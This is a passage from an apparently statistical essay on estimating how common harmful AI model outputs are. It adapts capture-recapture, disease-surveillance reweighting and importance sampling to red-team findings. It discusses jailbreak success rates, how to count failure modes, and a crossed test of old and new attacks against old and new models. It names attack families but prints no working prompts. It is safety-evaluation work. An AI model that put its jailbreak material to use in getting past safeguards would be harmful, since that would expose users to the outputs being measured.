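The analyst sees only the failures with $j \geq 1$, divided into those found by one campaign, two campaigns and so on. The share found by exactly $j$ campaigns is $P_j/(1-P_0)$. For $j \geq 1$, each $P_j$ depends only on the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^T$. If all of these averages are smaller by the same factor in a second population, both $P_j$ and $1-P_0$ shrink by that factor, so the shares stay the same. The two populations produce identical data but have different values of $P_0$. In the simplest case, adding 100 unfindable failures to 100 findable ones halves every average.

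*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) compares two common distributions for describing uneven detection, the logit-normal and the beta, over five rounds of searching.

| Assumed distribution | Found once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Missed for every 100 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1% | 23.1% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 9.5% | 83 |
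| Beta | 38.1% | 23.1% | 16.6% | 12.7% | 9.5% | 156 |

No realistic campaign could tell these rows apart, but the totals are 183 and 256.

Excluding items that are almost impossible to find doesn't solve the problem. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught during six rounds. Two distributions predict exactly the same data, but one implies 22 missed animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 15. The totals differ by only about 6% because most animals were caught. This uncertainty about the total is more serious when searches miss a large share, as they do in category B.

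In *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini reply that the total is identifiable once the analyst has chosen a family of distributions, such as the beta. Link accepts this but thinks it helps little, because analysts rarely have grounds for choosing one family over another.

Assumptions about how lists depend on each other raise the same difficulty. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) reanalyses four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, which together contain 4,400 people. The American Bar Association's list has 1,528 people, Human Rights Watch's has 685, and 108 are on both. If these two lists are independent, the total is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691. The original analysis in 2002 used a more complicated assumption about how all four lists were related.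 That assumption gives 16,941, which is 75% higher.

The researchers consider the first assumption more plausible because of what they know about how the two organisations worked. Both interviewed people in similar places, and neither made an overt effort to include or exclude the other's witnesses. The researchers think nobody should produce an estimate from data for which they can't justify such an assumption.

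Comparing pairs of lists can at least reveal some dependence. Applying the two-list formula to each of the six pairs in the Kosovo data gives totals from about 5,500 to 9,700, so the lists can't all be independent of one another. A developer with three or more red teams could make the same comparison. Agreement between the pairs would be weaker evidence of independence, because all the teams might miss the same failures.

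### Tests against known totals

Software engineers have checked these methods on documents with known defects. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992 with data from 13 review sessions, but they did not know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later tested the methods on four requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects, using results from groups of 12 and 13 professional inspectors.

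Capture-recapture estimates of the number of software defects tended to be too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) recommends the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

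A developer could scale up its next estimate by how far its earlier ones usually fell short, but the evidence for this from software inspections is mixed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that a correction based on experience improved their estimates. Briand and colleagues calibrated their models on errors from earlier inspections and identified theoretical limits to the approach, which their data confirmed.

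The bias can also change direction. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested capture-recapture on requirements documents with naturally occurring defects, and the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. They still helped show whether a document needed another inspection. A red team could similarly use capture-recapture to decide whether to test further, which requires much less accuracy than estimating prevalence.

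The Lean study didn't test whether two incomplete searches can reveal what both missed, because one of its two lists was complete. That list was an index of which parts of a large computer-checked proof use which others, and it also served as the correct answer. The researchers applied the two-list formula to the index and a simple text search, and got a total for uses across files that was 22% too high. A better text search gave a total 14% too high. Both errors came only from false matches in the text searches.

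The study does provide a real example of items that some searches can't find. The simple text search found 97% of uses within a file but only 16% of uses across files. Some uses are created automatically and have no name in the text, so a text search can't find them. Even the better search missed 40,949 of 74,660 uses across files, although the study doesn't separate the uses with no name in the text from those that a more careful search might have found.

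Theodoro's study of missing AI agent actions is a more direct test of the method. In its live runs, two telemetry logs recorded the agents' actions as they happened, and the final state of the environment served as a third record. The components that delivered the two logs failed together, so the logs lost many of the same actions. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from all three records.

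As reported earlier, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs kept for analysis. Counting the 23 discarded runs as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. When the estimate used only the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Two teams that use the same methods could produce a similar underestimate.

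The final state helped because it missed actions for a different reason than the telemetry logs did. Later actions had overwritten or undone the missing ones. The final state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so actions missing from both logs were almost as likely as the others to appear there. A developer could look for a similar contrast by pairing human testers with an automated attacker, but would still have to show that the two differ in which failures they find easily.

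Theodoro also simulated losses on complete recorded data, using a related estimator. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the interval contained the true count only 18.7% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so the output gave no sign of the problem. Much stronger dependence was easier to notice. With four-fifths more of those actions lost, the interval contained the true count 90.7% of the time, but its average width grew from about 39 actions to about 1,900.

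Losing 12 consecutive actions at a time reduced the success rate to 55.9%. A wider interval that allowed for variation between episodes restored the rate to about 95% in that simulation. Red-teamers can also miss failures in groups, for example when one trick reveals several failures and nobody thinks of it. The simulations were exploratory and used data from one test system, so the percentages wouldn't apply to red-teaming, but they show that a moderate violation of the assumptions can ruin the estimate without any visible sign.

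### When two jailbreaks are the same failure mode

The overlap between two teams also depends on how an analyst matches their findings. In category B, the teams found 40 failure modes each and shared four. If the analyst misses one of the shared failures, the estimate rises from 400 to 533. If the analyst counts two different failures as the same, it falls to 320. In category A, where the teams shared 30, one such mistake would change the estimate by only about three failure modes.

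Log records are easier to match because they can carry identifiers. In Theodoro's simulations with exact identifiers, the interval contained the true count about 95% of the time in each of two settings. Matching records by the action's effect instead reduced this to 89.3% in one setting and 40.1% in the other, because some different actions had the same effect. When 5% of the lines appeared twice in all three logs, the interval contained the true count only 9.4% of the time.

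Two jailbreaks rarely have identical wording, so red-teamers need a looser rule for counting them as the same failure mode. One option is to ask whether a single fix would stop both, which is how Frankl and colleagues define a failure region in software. But a developer may not know what a fix will stop until after making it, and retraining a model could stop many jailbreaks that have little in common. Another option is to match findings by technique and kind of harm. This is easier before a fix exists, but people still have to decide how broad a "technique" is.

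Security researchers already face this problem when AI models report flaws in software. Appen's *Security Benchmark* describes models that split one flaw into several findings or report it more than once. Its accuracy scores differ by up to 12 percentage points depending on whether a finding must match a flaw exactly or only belong to the same family.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) uses an AI judge to match findings to known flaws and counts a match only if a person confirms it. This check removes false matches but doesn't recover matches the judge overlooks, so the paper presents the share of known flaws found as a minimum. In capture-recapture, overlooked matches between teams' findings would make the estimated total too high.

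Ecologists have models that allow for misidentified animals. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) applies one to black bears in Michigan identified from DNA, and finds evidence of identification errors. A red-team analyst could adapt such a model, but would probably learn more by having several people independently match the same findings and recalculating the total from each person's matches.

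Defining failure modes broadly makes it easier to match findings between teams and need not change the prevalence estimate. But the search of the developer's logs then has to detect every variant of a failure mode, including those that no tester wrote.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

Analysts who can't justify independence may still be able to say how dependent two teams could reasonably be. Let $a$ be the number of failure modes that both teams found, $b$ the number only team 1 found, $c$ the number only team 2 found, and $u$ the unknown number that neither found. The odds ratio between the teams is

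$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{a\,u}{b\,c}$$

It compares the odds that team 1 finds a failure that team 2 found with the odds that it finds one that team 2 missed. Independent teams have an odds ratio of 1, and teams that search alike have a higher one. If the analyst can assume that the odds ratio lies between $\eta$ and $\xi$, then

$$a+b+c+\eta\,\frac{bc}{a} \;\leq\; N \;\leq\; a+b+c+\xi\,\frac{bc}{a}$$

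Sun and colleagues derive these limits and show how to widen them to allow for chance. With more than two teams, the analyst can limit the odds ratio for several pairs of teams and keep only the totals that satisfy every limit. The table applies the formula to the running example without allowing for chance.

| Assumed odds ratio | Total in category A | Total in category B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 100 | 400 |
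| Between 1/2 and 2 | 90 to 120 | 238 to 724 |
| Between 1/5 and 5 | 84 to 180 | 141 to 1,696 |

The ranges for B are wide, but they can still show which category has more failure modes. If the odds ratio is between 1/2 and 2 in both categories, B must have more than A, even though the teams found slightly fewer in B. This conclusion holds until the limits widen to about 1/4 and 4, when it becomes uncertain.

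Those limits may still be too narrow. The odds ratio in category A would be 6 if there were 100 extra failures that neither team could find, and it is about 21 for the two teams in the first table that favoured the same half.

In the Kosovo data, raising the assumed odds ratio between the two lists from 1 to about 1.4 increases the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942. An odds ratio of about 2 would produce the rival estimate of 16,941. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues consider that strong dependence, but they also give a reason to expect some: Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly based on reports of violations.

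Theodoro tried a similar range on the live runs, assuming an odds ratio between 1 and 1.5. The resulting intervals contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs, compared with 269 for the original method, but were about a quarter wider on average. Theodoro chose this range after seeing the results, so this doesn't show that an analyst could have set it in advance.

A developer could try to measure the odds ratio by planting failures in a test model and asking both teams to look for them. Because it would know every planted failure, it could count the ones both teams missed. But planted failures may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so a limit on the odds ratio learned from them could be wrong. Calibration on earlier software inspections was limited for the same reason.

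A lower limit on what every team missed is easier to defend than an upper one. If the teams are more likely to search in similar ways than to divide the work, the ordinary estimate is probably a lower limit. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one standard estimator of the undetected share converges to a lower bound when detection varies in an unknown way.

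*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) proposes estimating only how many individuals have a chance of detection above some threshold. This gave much smaller errors than estimating the total, even when the total was the quantity of interest. A red team could use this method to estimate how many failures similar testing could reasonably be expected to find. The estimate would give no upper bound on the harm that users encounter from failures below the threshold.

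## Whether a change in prevalence can be told from a change in searching

Capture-recapture requires every team to search the same model version. Developers also want to know whether harmful output becomes more or less common between versions, when the model, its users and its testers all change.

### Two explanations for the same increase

In category B of the running example, a team with a 10% chance of finding each of 400 failure modes found 40. Suppose a team tests the next version of the model and finds 80. The new version might have 800 failure modes, each still with a 10% chance of being found. Or it might still have 400, and better tools might have raised the chance to 20%. Either way, the team would expect to find 80. If each failure mode is as frequent in ordinary use as before, prevalence has doubled if there are 800 and hasn't changed if there are 400.

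A longer series of campaigns doesn't settle the matter. If the number of failure modes grows at rate $\beta$ per campaign and detection probability at rate $\alpha$, the expected number of findings in campaign $t$ is

$$E[F_t] = N_0 e^{\beta t} \times p_0 e^{\alpha t} = N_0\,p_0\,e^{(\alpha+\beta)t}$$

so the counts reveal only the sum of the two rates.

An analyst can adjust for recorded changes in the search only if the search sometimes changes while the model stays the same. If every new version also gets more hours of testing and better tools, a regression will fit equally well whether it attributes the rise in findings to the hours, the tools or the model.

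The analyst then has to decide which covariates affect detection and which affect the true number of cases. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, simulated a disease with one covariate of each kind. Their model recovered the true counts well when they assigned both covariates correctly, but did worse than a model with no covariates when they swapped the two. They suggest leaving out a covariate if there is substantial doubt about where it belongs. In red-teaming, the number of languages a model supports would be a doubtful case, because a new language can add failure modes and change how easily testers find them.

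Changing the grader can also change the measured rate of harmful outputs when the model has stayed the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when they graded responses by searching for keywords and 2.7% when an AI model graded them by stated criteria. A developer that switched graders between campaigns would have to regrade the old responses before comparing the results.

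### Reweighting by the chance of getting tested

Between 2009 and 2017, the number of recorded gonorrhoea cases per 100,000 people in the United States rose by 75%, mostly among men. Over the same period, health authorities recommended more frequent screening for some of the people most at risk. Young, Willis and colleagues (2019), in *More testing or more disease?*, set out what an analyst would have to assume to separate the two explanations. They start from

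$$\Pr(\text{infected and tested}) = \Pr(\text{tested} \mid \text{infected}) \times \Pr(\text{infected})$$

which has the same form as the equation for red-team findings. The quantity they want is counterfactual: the share of people who would have tested positive if everyone had taken a test. To estimate it, they divide each positive result by the chance that a person with the same recorded features, such as age and earlier infections, got tested. Unlike Huggins and Alho, they can estimate that chance directly, because they assume records of the people who didn't get tested as well as those who did.

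Suppose a town has 1,000 people at high risk, of whom 10% are infected, and 9,000 at low risk, of whom 1% are infected. From one year to the next, only the number of high-risk people who get tested changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk people tested | 200 | 600 |
| Low-risk people tested | 900 | 900 |
| Positive tests, high risk | 20 | 60 |
| Positive tests, low risk | 9 | 9 |
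| All positive tests | 29 | 69 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Infections estimated by reweighting | 190 | 190 |

The number of positive tests more than doubles, and dividing by the number of tests doesn't remove the increase. Reweighting gives the correct total of 190 infections in both years, from 20/0.2 + 9/0.1 in the first and 60/0.6 + 9/0.1 in the second.

The method needs four assumptions:

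- Among people with the same recorded features, those who get tested are no more or less likely to be infected than the rest (conditional exchangeability). This fails if symptoms send people to get tested and nobody records the symptoms.
- People with every combination of features have some chance of getting tested (positivity).
- Testing doesn't change whether someone has the disease, and the result shows the status that the analyst wants to know (consistency).
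- The test makes no errors.

Young and colleagues explain the reasoning without applying it to the gonorrhoea data, so they don't estimate how much of the 75% was real.

Red-teaming violates the first two assumptions badly. Testers try a prompt because they suspect it will work, but they rarely record why, and they have almost no reason to try most of what ordinary users type. The method suits reviews of real conversations much better, especially if the developer chooses at random which ones to read. Young and colleagues point out that exchangeability is guaranteed if investigators choose whom to test at random, with probabilities that depend only on recorded features. Pinterest samples this way, so Pinterest can change its targeting from month to month without creating a false trend.

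### Using the delay before discovery

Researchers who study autism disagree about whether rising diagnoses reflect more cases or better detection. In the preprint *Time-to-event estimation of birth year prevalence trends*, MacInnis (2020) proposes using children's ages at first diagnosis to tell the two apart.

The preprint illustrates the problem with invented data on children born in 20 successive years. Under one explanation, the share of children with the condition rises by about 10% a year and the chance of diagnosis stays constant. Under another, the share with the condition stays constant, but the yearly chance of diagnosing a child who has it rises by about 14% a year. A third combines both kinds of change. All three produce similar curves for the share of children diagnosed by age ten, and a single exponential curve fits them all reasonably well, but the ages at diagnosis differ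 greatly between them.

If more children have the condition, diagnoses rise in the same proportion at every age. If detection improves, diagnoses come earlier and leave fewer cases to find later. In the simplest version, where a share $P$ of children have a condition that doctors could diagnose from birth, and each undiagnosed case has a constant chance $h$ of diagnosis each year, the share first diagnosed at age $A$ is

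$$D_A = P\,h\,(1-h)^A$$

Changing $P$ makes the whole curve higher or lower, while changing $h$ also changes how quickly it falls.

A developer could apply this to repeated rounds of red-teaming on an unchanged model, counting each failure mode only when testers first find it. The table shows this for the example where findings doubled from 40 to 80.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
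| Old model: 400 failure modes, 10% detection | 40 | 36 | 32 | 29 |
| New model: 800 failure modes, 10% detection | 80 | 72 | 65 | 58 |
| New model: 400 failure modes, 20% detection | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 |

The two explanations for the new model predict the same result in round 1 but different results in round 2. A fall from 80 in round 1 to 72 in round 2 implies a detection probability of 10%, and therefore 800 failure modes. A fall to 64 implies a detection probability of 20%, and therefore 400 failure modes.

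This works only if all undiscovered failure modes are about equally easy to find. Suppose the new model has 100 failure modes with a 50% chance of detection in each round and 600 with a 5% chance. Testers would find 80 in round 1 but only about 54 more in round 2, because they would already have found half of the easy ones. The analyst would estimate a detection probability of about 33% and a total of about 240 failure modes, when the true total is 700. In *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* (MacInnis, 2021), the peer-reviewed version of the preprint, a similar violation of the equal-detection assumption shifted the estimated trend in prevalence by only 1%. But in that simulation, half the cases were only twice as likely to be diagnosed as the other half, and failure modes probably differ far more than that.

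Red-teaming also makes it hard to measure the delay. Developers fix what testers find, and one fix can remove related failures before anyone discovers them. Testers reuse attacks that worked on the previous version, so they almost immediately find any failure that survived the update. Analysts would have to count these inherited failures separately from new ones.

MacInnis's full method lets the chance of diagnosis change from year to year and fits many birth years together. A standard regression can't separate the effects of birth year, age and year of diagnosis, because the first two add up to the third, so infinitely many combinations of effects fit equally well. The same problem arises for a model, because its release date plus the time since release equals the date of the campaign. MacInnis cites an autism study that avoided this problem by adding a constraint, but a critic replied that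 the same approach could as easily have reached the opposite conclusion. MacInnis instead derives the pattern of ages at diagnosis from the shrinking pool of undiagnosed cases.

Both versions of the paper test the method only on simulated data, and the later one acknowledges that it doesn't prove mathematically that the trends are identifiable. In simulations with half a million births a year, the estimated trends were very close to the true ones. But when the analysis assumed that all cases were diagnosable by age two and the true age was three, it underestimated the growth in prevalence by about a fifth and found an improvement in diagnosis of almost 4% a year that hadn't happened. MacInnis notes that this error was obvious from comparing the model with the data. A red team with 80 findings would find such an error much harder to spot.

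### Setting the level of detection from outside

Under-reporting models don't try to recover the level of detection from counts alone. Stoner and colleagues used one for tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014. If $\lambda_{t,s}$ is the expected number of true cases in year $t$ and region $s$, and $\pi_{t,s}$ is the chance that the health system records a case, the recorded count $z_{t,s}$ follows

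$$z_{t,s} \sim \text{Poisson}(\pi_{t,s}\,\lambda_{t,s})$$

The model has separate regressions for $\pi$ and $\lambda$, both of which can vary over time. The researchers based their prior for the average level of $\pi$ on World Health Organization estimates that Brazil had detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in the three years. A prior is a range of values treated as plausible before the model is fitted to the counts.

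Covariates could then help explain differences between regions. The estimated chance of recording a case was about a third lower where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment within a day than where more than 90% did. But in simulations, a narrow prior centred on the wrong level gave intervals that often missed the true counts. Including some places with complete counts reduced the uncertainty more than narrowing the prior did.

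A model of Morocco's COVID-19 epidemic shows how much the prior can matter. Assadouq, Ait Touchent and Qmira (2026), in *Bayesian Estimation of COVID-19 Under-Reporting with Time-Varying Rates*, estimated that the country reported 10.7% of infections at the start of the epidemic and 11.5% by mid-2022. They concluded that 30.6% of the population had caught the virus, compared with 3.2% in official reports. But their prior for the initial reporting rate had a mean of 10%, and their prior for the trend was narrow. If its stated spread of 0.1 is a standard deviation, there was about a 95% prior probability that the odds of reporting would change by less than about a fifth over the whole period. The small estimated change is therefore weak evidence that reporting was stable. The paper also cites a national survey that found antibodies in about 28.5% of people by early 2021, before the Delta and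 Omicron waves, which suggests that 30.6% is too low for mid-2022.

A developer could estimate the detection rate separately by planting the same failures in each model version and counting how many the testers find. If testers found 10% of them in one campaign and 20% in the next, better detection could explain all of a rise from 40 real findings to 80. The planted failures would have to be about as hard to find as real ones, and testers would have to not recognise them from the previous campaign.

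A repeated random sample of real conversations is better evidence of a change in prevalence. *Challenges in the case-based surveillance of infectious diseases* argues that random sampling measures infection more reliably than case counts because it depends on fewer processes that nobody fully understands. A repeated survey can still measure the bias of a targeted search better at some times than at others. The English COVID-19 data that Nicholson and colleagues used provided much less information about this bias before October 2020 and after February 2021.

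### When past findings direct the next search

Some red-teamers, as the review of earlier exercises found, keep returning to areas where harmful output came easily.

Dividing testers' hours according to past findings can make a chance difference permanent. Suppose every version of a model has 100 failure modes in hate speech and 100 in fraud, and the chance of finding each one is 0.4 times the share of hours that testers spend on its category. The first campaign divides its hours equally, so it should find 20 in each category, but by chance it finds 24 in hate speech and 16 in fraud. If the next campaign divides its hours in proportion to those findings, 60% to 40%, it should find 24 and 16 again. This second difference would come entirely from how the team divided its time, though it could be mistaken for independent confirmation of the first.

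If the team instead spends 80% of its hours on hate speech, it should find 32 failures there and 8 in fraud. Hate speech would seem a third more common than before and fraud half as common, although neither had changed.

*Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (Sharvit and Mandel, September 2026) models this feedback, with prostate cancer as one example. Men whose relatives have been diagnosed get screened more often, so doctors find more of their cancers, which adds to the recorded family history of the next generation. Family history can then look like a stronger risk factor than it is.

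In the researchers' most uneven scenario, the chance of detecting an event is 85% for people with a very recent event on record and 5% for people with none. If both groups have the same true risk, the first appears to have 17 times the risk of the second (0.85/0.05). If the first group's true risk is three times the second's, it appears to be 48.7 times as high when the event is rare. The distortion came from the differences in detection between groups, not from the average level of detection. When the researchers gave every group the uneven scenario's average detection probability of 35%, the true ratio of 3 appeared as 2.9.

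They chose these probabilities for illustration, so the figures don't predict the size of the bias in any real registry or red team. They warn that their model can't generally correct the bias without outside information about detection. They recommend using it for sensitivity analysis, calculating what the true risk would be under different assumptions about detection. For example, one published study found that men with a family history had 2.3 times the odds of prostate cancer. If doctors detect 52% of cancers in these men and 38% in others, the model implies a true risk ratio of about 1.7.

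The researchers compare this feedback to predictive policing, where sending officers to places with many discovered crimes leads to more discoveries there. Red-teamers create the same kind of loop when they return to categories where they found failures before. But unlike cancer registries, which often lack data on who was screened, a red team can record the hours it spends on each category. It could also reserve a fixed number of hours for every category in every campaign, whatever earlier campaigns found, and use only the findings from those hours to look for trends. Testers could still spend the remaining hours wherever they expect the most failures.

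### Testing both models with both sets of attacks

A developer can separate changes in the model from changes in the attacks by running both the old and new attacks against both the old and new models. Suppose these are the shares of attack goals met:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 10% | 5% |
| New attacks | 20% | 10% |

Ordinary reporting would include only the old attacks on the old model and the new attacks on the new model. Both rates are 10%, so the model would seem no safer. The full table shows that the new model is half as susceptible to either set of attacks, and that the new attacks are twice as strong against either model. The two changes cancel out:

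$$10\% \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 10\%$$

The developer has to keep the old model and its safeguards available, and use the same goals, grader and number of attempts in all four tests. A fixed set of attack prompts makes this easier. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories, with 11 attack methods to make 660 prompts. A developer could run a set like this on each new model and compare results by category, although ten questions per category would give only rough estimates.

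Real results are rarely as consistent as the invented ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used the same two families of attack on three models. Overall, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1, a threefold increase. For one of the families, which tries to persuade the model in a single message, the rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, or about 18-fold. Because the increase depends on the attack, a developer should report each row of a crossed table separately instead of averaging the rows. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which tested 30 attacks on ten models, warns that small or outdated sets of attacks can miss weaknesses that newer methods exploit.

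Training the new model on the old attacks spoils the comparison. The developer might get these results instead.

| | Old model | New model, trained on the old attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 10% | 1% |
| New attacks | 20% | 20% |

The new model is just as susceptible as the old one to attacks it hasn't trained on, even though results from the old attacks suggest a tenfold improvement. Old attacks may eventually stop working altogether, and their success rate then can't show any further improvement. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), four earlier attacks all had a success rate of 0% against GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of requests, while a newer attack still had some success.

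Even without such training, old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. Testers keep the attacks that worked, and some worked only because of a quirk of the old model. Those attacks would succeed less often against any other model, including an equally susceptible one. Attacks that testers developed against the new model have the opposite bias, since they may depend on quirks the old model doesn't have.

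The developer could limit these problems by randomly dividing each campaign's attacks in two, training on one half and keeping the other for testing. The reserved half should contain no close copies of the training attacks. If the new model resisted the training half much better than the reserved half, it would have learned to block particular attacks more than to refuse the underlying requests. However, the new model may remain open to the attacks held back. The developer could also reserve some attacks that testers wrote without access to either model, so that these aren't tailored to one model's weaknesses.

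A crossed test measures susceptibility to attack, which is only one part of prevalence. In the earlier example, prevalence was about 4 per 100,000 responses, and about 3 of those 4 were replies to prompts that hadn't requested the harmful output. If an update halved the model's compliance with harmful requests from 20% to 10% and changed nothing else, prevalence would fall only to about 3.5. If the number of harmful requests also tripled, prevalence would rise to about 4.5, even though the model complied with them half as often.

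To tell how much of a change in prevalence came from the model and how much from its users, a developer would have to run the old and new models on both older and newer samples of ordinary messages, instead of on attacks. OpenAI's deployment simulation does part of this by giving users' old messages to a new model. The developer could also give newer messages to the old model, then compare the rates of harmful outputs for all four combinations. It could not simply convert each red-team campaign's results into prevalence, because the ratio between the two can change from one release to the next.

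## Outputs too rare to appear in a sample

A sample of ordinary messages can reveal a change in prevalence only if it contains some harmful responses, and a sample of practical size is unlikely to contain the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, but a service with a billion conversations a day would produce it 100 times daily.

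The best reason to keep using adversarial prompts is that testers can search for failures that a random sample would almost never contain. To estimate how often these failures occur, however, an analyst has to know how likely each prompt was to come up, both in the search and in ordinary use.

### What an empty sample can show

Suppose a developer grades $n$ random responses and none is harmful. If the true prevalence is $\theta$, the chance of this result is $(1-\theta)^n$. The highest prevalence that would still give an empty sample 5% of the time is therefore

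$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper limit. Finding no harmful responses in 50,000, for example, gives a limit of 6 per 100,000.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a major blood vessel injury. The upper limits on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, so some of the series were weak evidence of safety.

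The next table shows how many responses a developer would have to grade, without finding a harmful one, to establish various limits.

| Upper limit on prevalence | Responses needed, none harmful | Harmful responses a day at that limit, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per 100,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 per billion | 3 billion | 1 |

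These sizes are minimums, because a sample can contain a harmful response even when prevalence is below the limit. In category B of the running example, prevalence is 0.4 per 100,000, so a sample of 300,000 responses would contain 1.2 harmful ones on average and none only about 30% of the time. The sizes also assume that the grader detects every harmful response. If it detects only 80%, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$.

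Drug safety has a similar problem with side effects that nobody saw in trials but that doctors or patients report once the drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating a side effect's frequency from such reports and instead recommends the rule of three, which divides three by the number of patients studied. Because the result is an upper limit, it can make a side effect look more common than it is. Red-team findings are also a poor basis for calculating frequency.

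The rule also works for adversarial test sets, but the limit then applies only to prompts like those in the set. Kaur calculates that a model with no harmful responses to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public test set, has an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This result doesn't limit prevalence in ordinary use unless something links the two kinds of prompt.

Test sets also tend to contain groups of similar prompts, which provide less information than independent ones. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten rewordings, with a correlation of only 0.1 between results within a group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

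A skilled campaign can provide much more evidence per prompt. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts, none producing harm, to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the developer would have to measure how often the campaign breaks a model known to be unsafe and how often it breaks acceptable ones. Even then, the result helps the developer judge whether the model is unsafe or acceptable, but doesn't estimate how often users encounter harm.

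### Searching with known probabilities

Importance sampling can estimate a rare frequency from a search that deliberately concentrates on likely failures. Let $u(x)$ be the chance that an ordinary prompt is $x$, $s(x)$ the chance that the search picks $x$, and $\phi(x)$ the prompt-level probability, which is the chance that one response to $x$ is harmful. Then

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_x u(x)\,\phi(x) = \sum_x s(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{s(x)}\,\phi(x)$$

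The second sum is an average over the search results, each weighted by the probability of its prompt in ordinary use divided by its probability in the search. The developer chooses $s(x)$, as Pinterest does when it samples posts, rather than having to estimate it, as in capture-recapture.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 in ordinary use asks for something dangerous. The developer sorts the prompts in its logs into dangerous requests and everything else, then draws 500 at random from each group and tests one response to each.

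| | Dangerous requests | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary prompts | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of the search | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Harmful responses found, of 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Contribution to prevalence, per 100,000 | 1 | 0 |

The 50 harmful responses contribute 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 per 100,000, to the estimated rate, with a standard error of about 13%. A simple random sample would need about 5.5 million responses to be as precise.

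The right-hand column is much less reassuring because, by the rule of three, finding no harmful responses in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 600 per 100,000 among everything else. A single harmful response among those 500 would have raised the estimate from 1 to 201 per 100,000.

If the developer had left out the second group, the formula would still have given 1 per 100,000, no matter how often those prompts led to harm. Importance sampling is valid only if the search has some chance of reaching every prompt that ordinary users might type and that might produce harm. A very small chance is enough, but it can make the estimate unstable, as in capture-recapture.

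In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling over prompts as a way to estimate how often random prompts would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). They used three very small models and ran more than 4 billion random prompts to find the true rates, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With about 65,000 runs, importance sampling gave better estimates than both random sampling and methods that extrapolate from the model's internal calculations.

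But Wu and Hilton defined the distribution of prompts themselves, choosing each token independently, so they could calculate $u(x)$ exactly. Nobody has such a formula for the prompts people type. The method also depends on finding prompts that produce the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searches for the rarest outputs often find no such prompt, and the estimate is then zero. A method can return zero nearly every time even if its estimates are right on average.

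### Many responses to one prompt

Importance sampling is easier for responses than for prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every token it produces, so researchers with access to the model can calculate exactly how likely a given response was.

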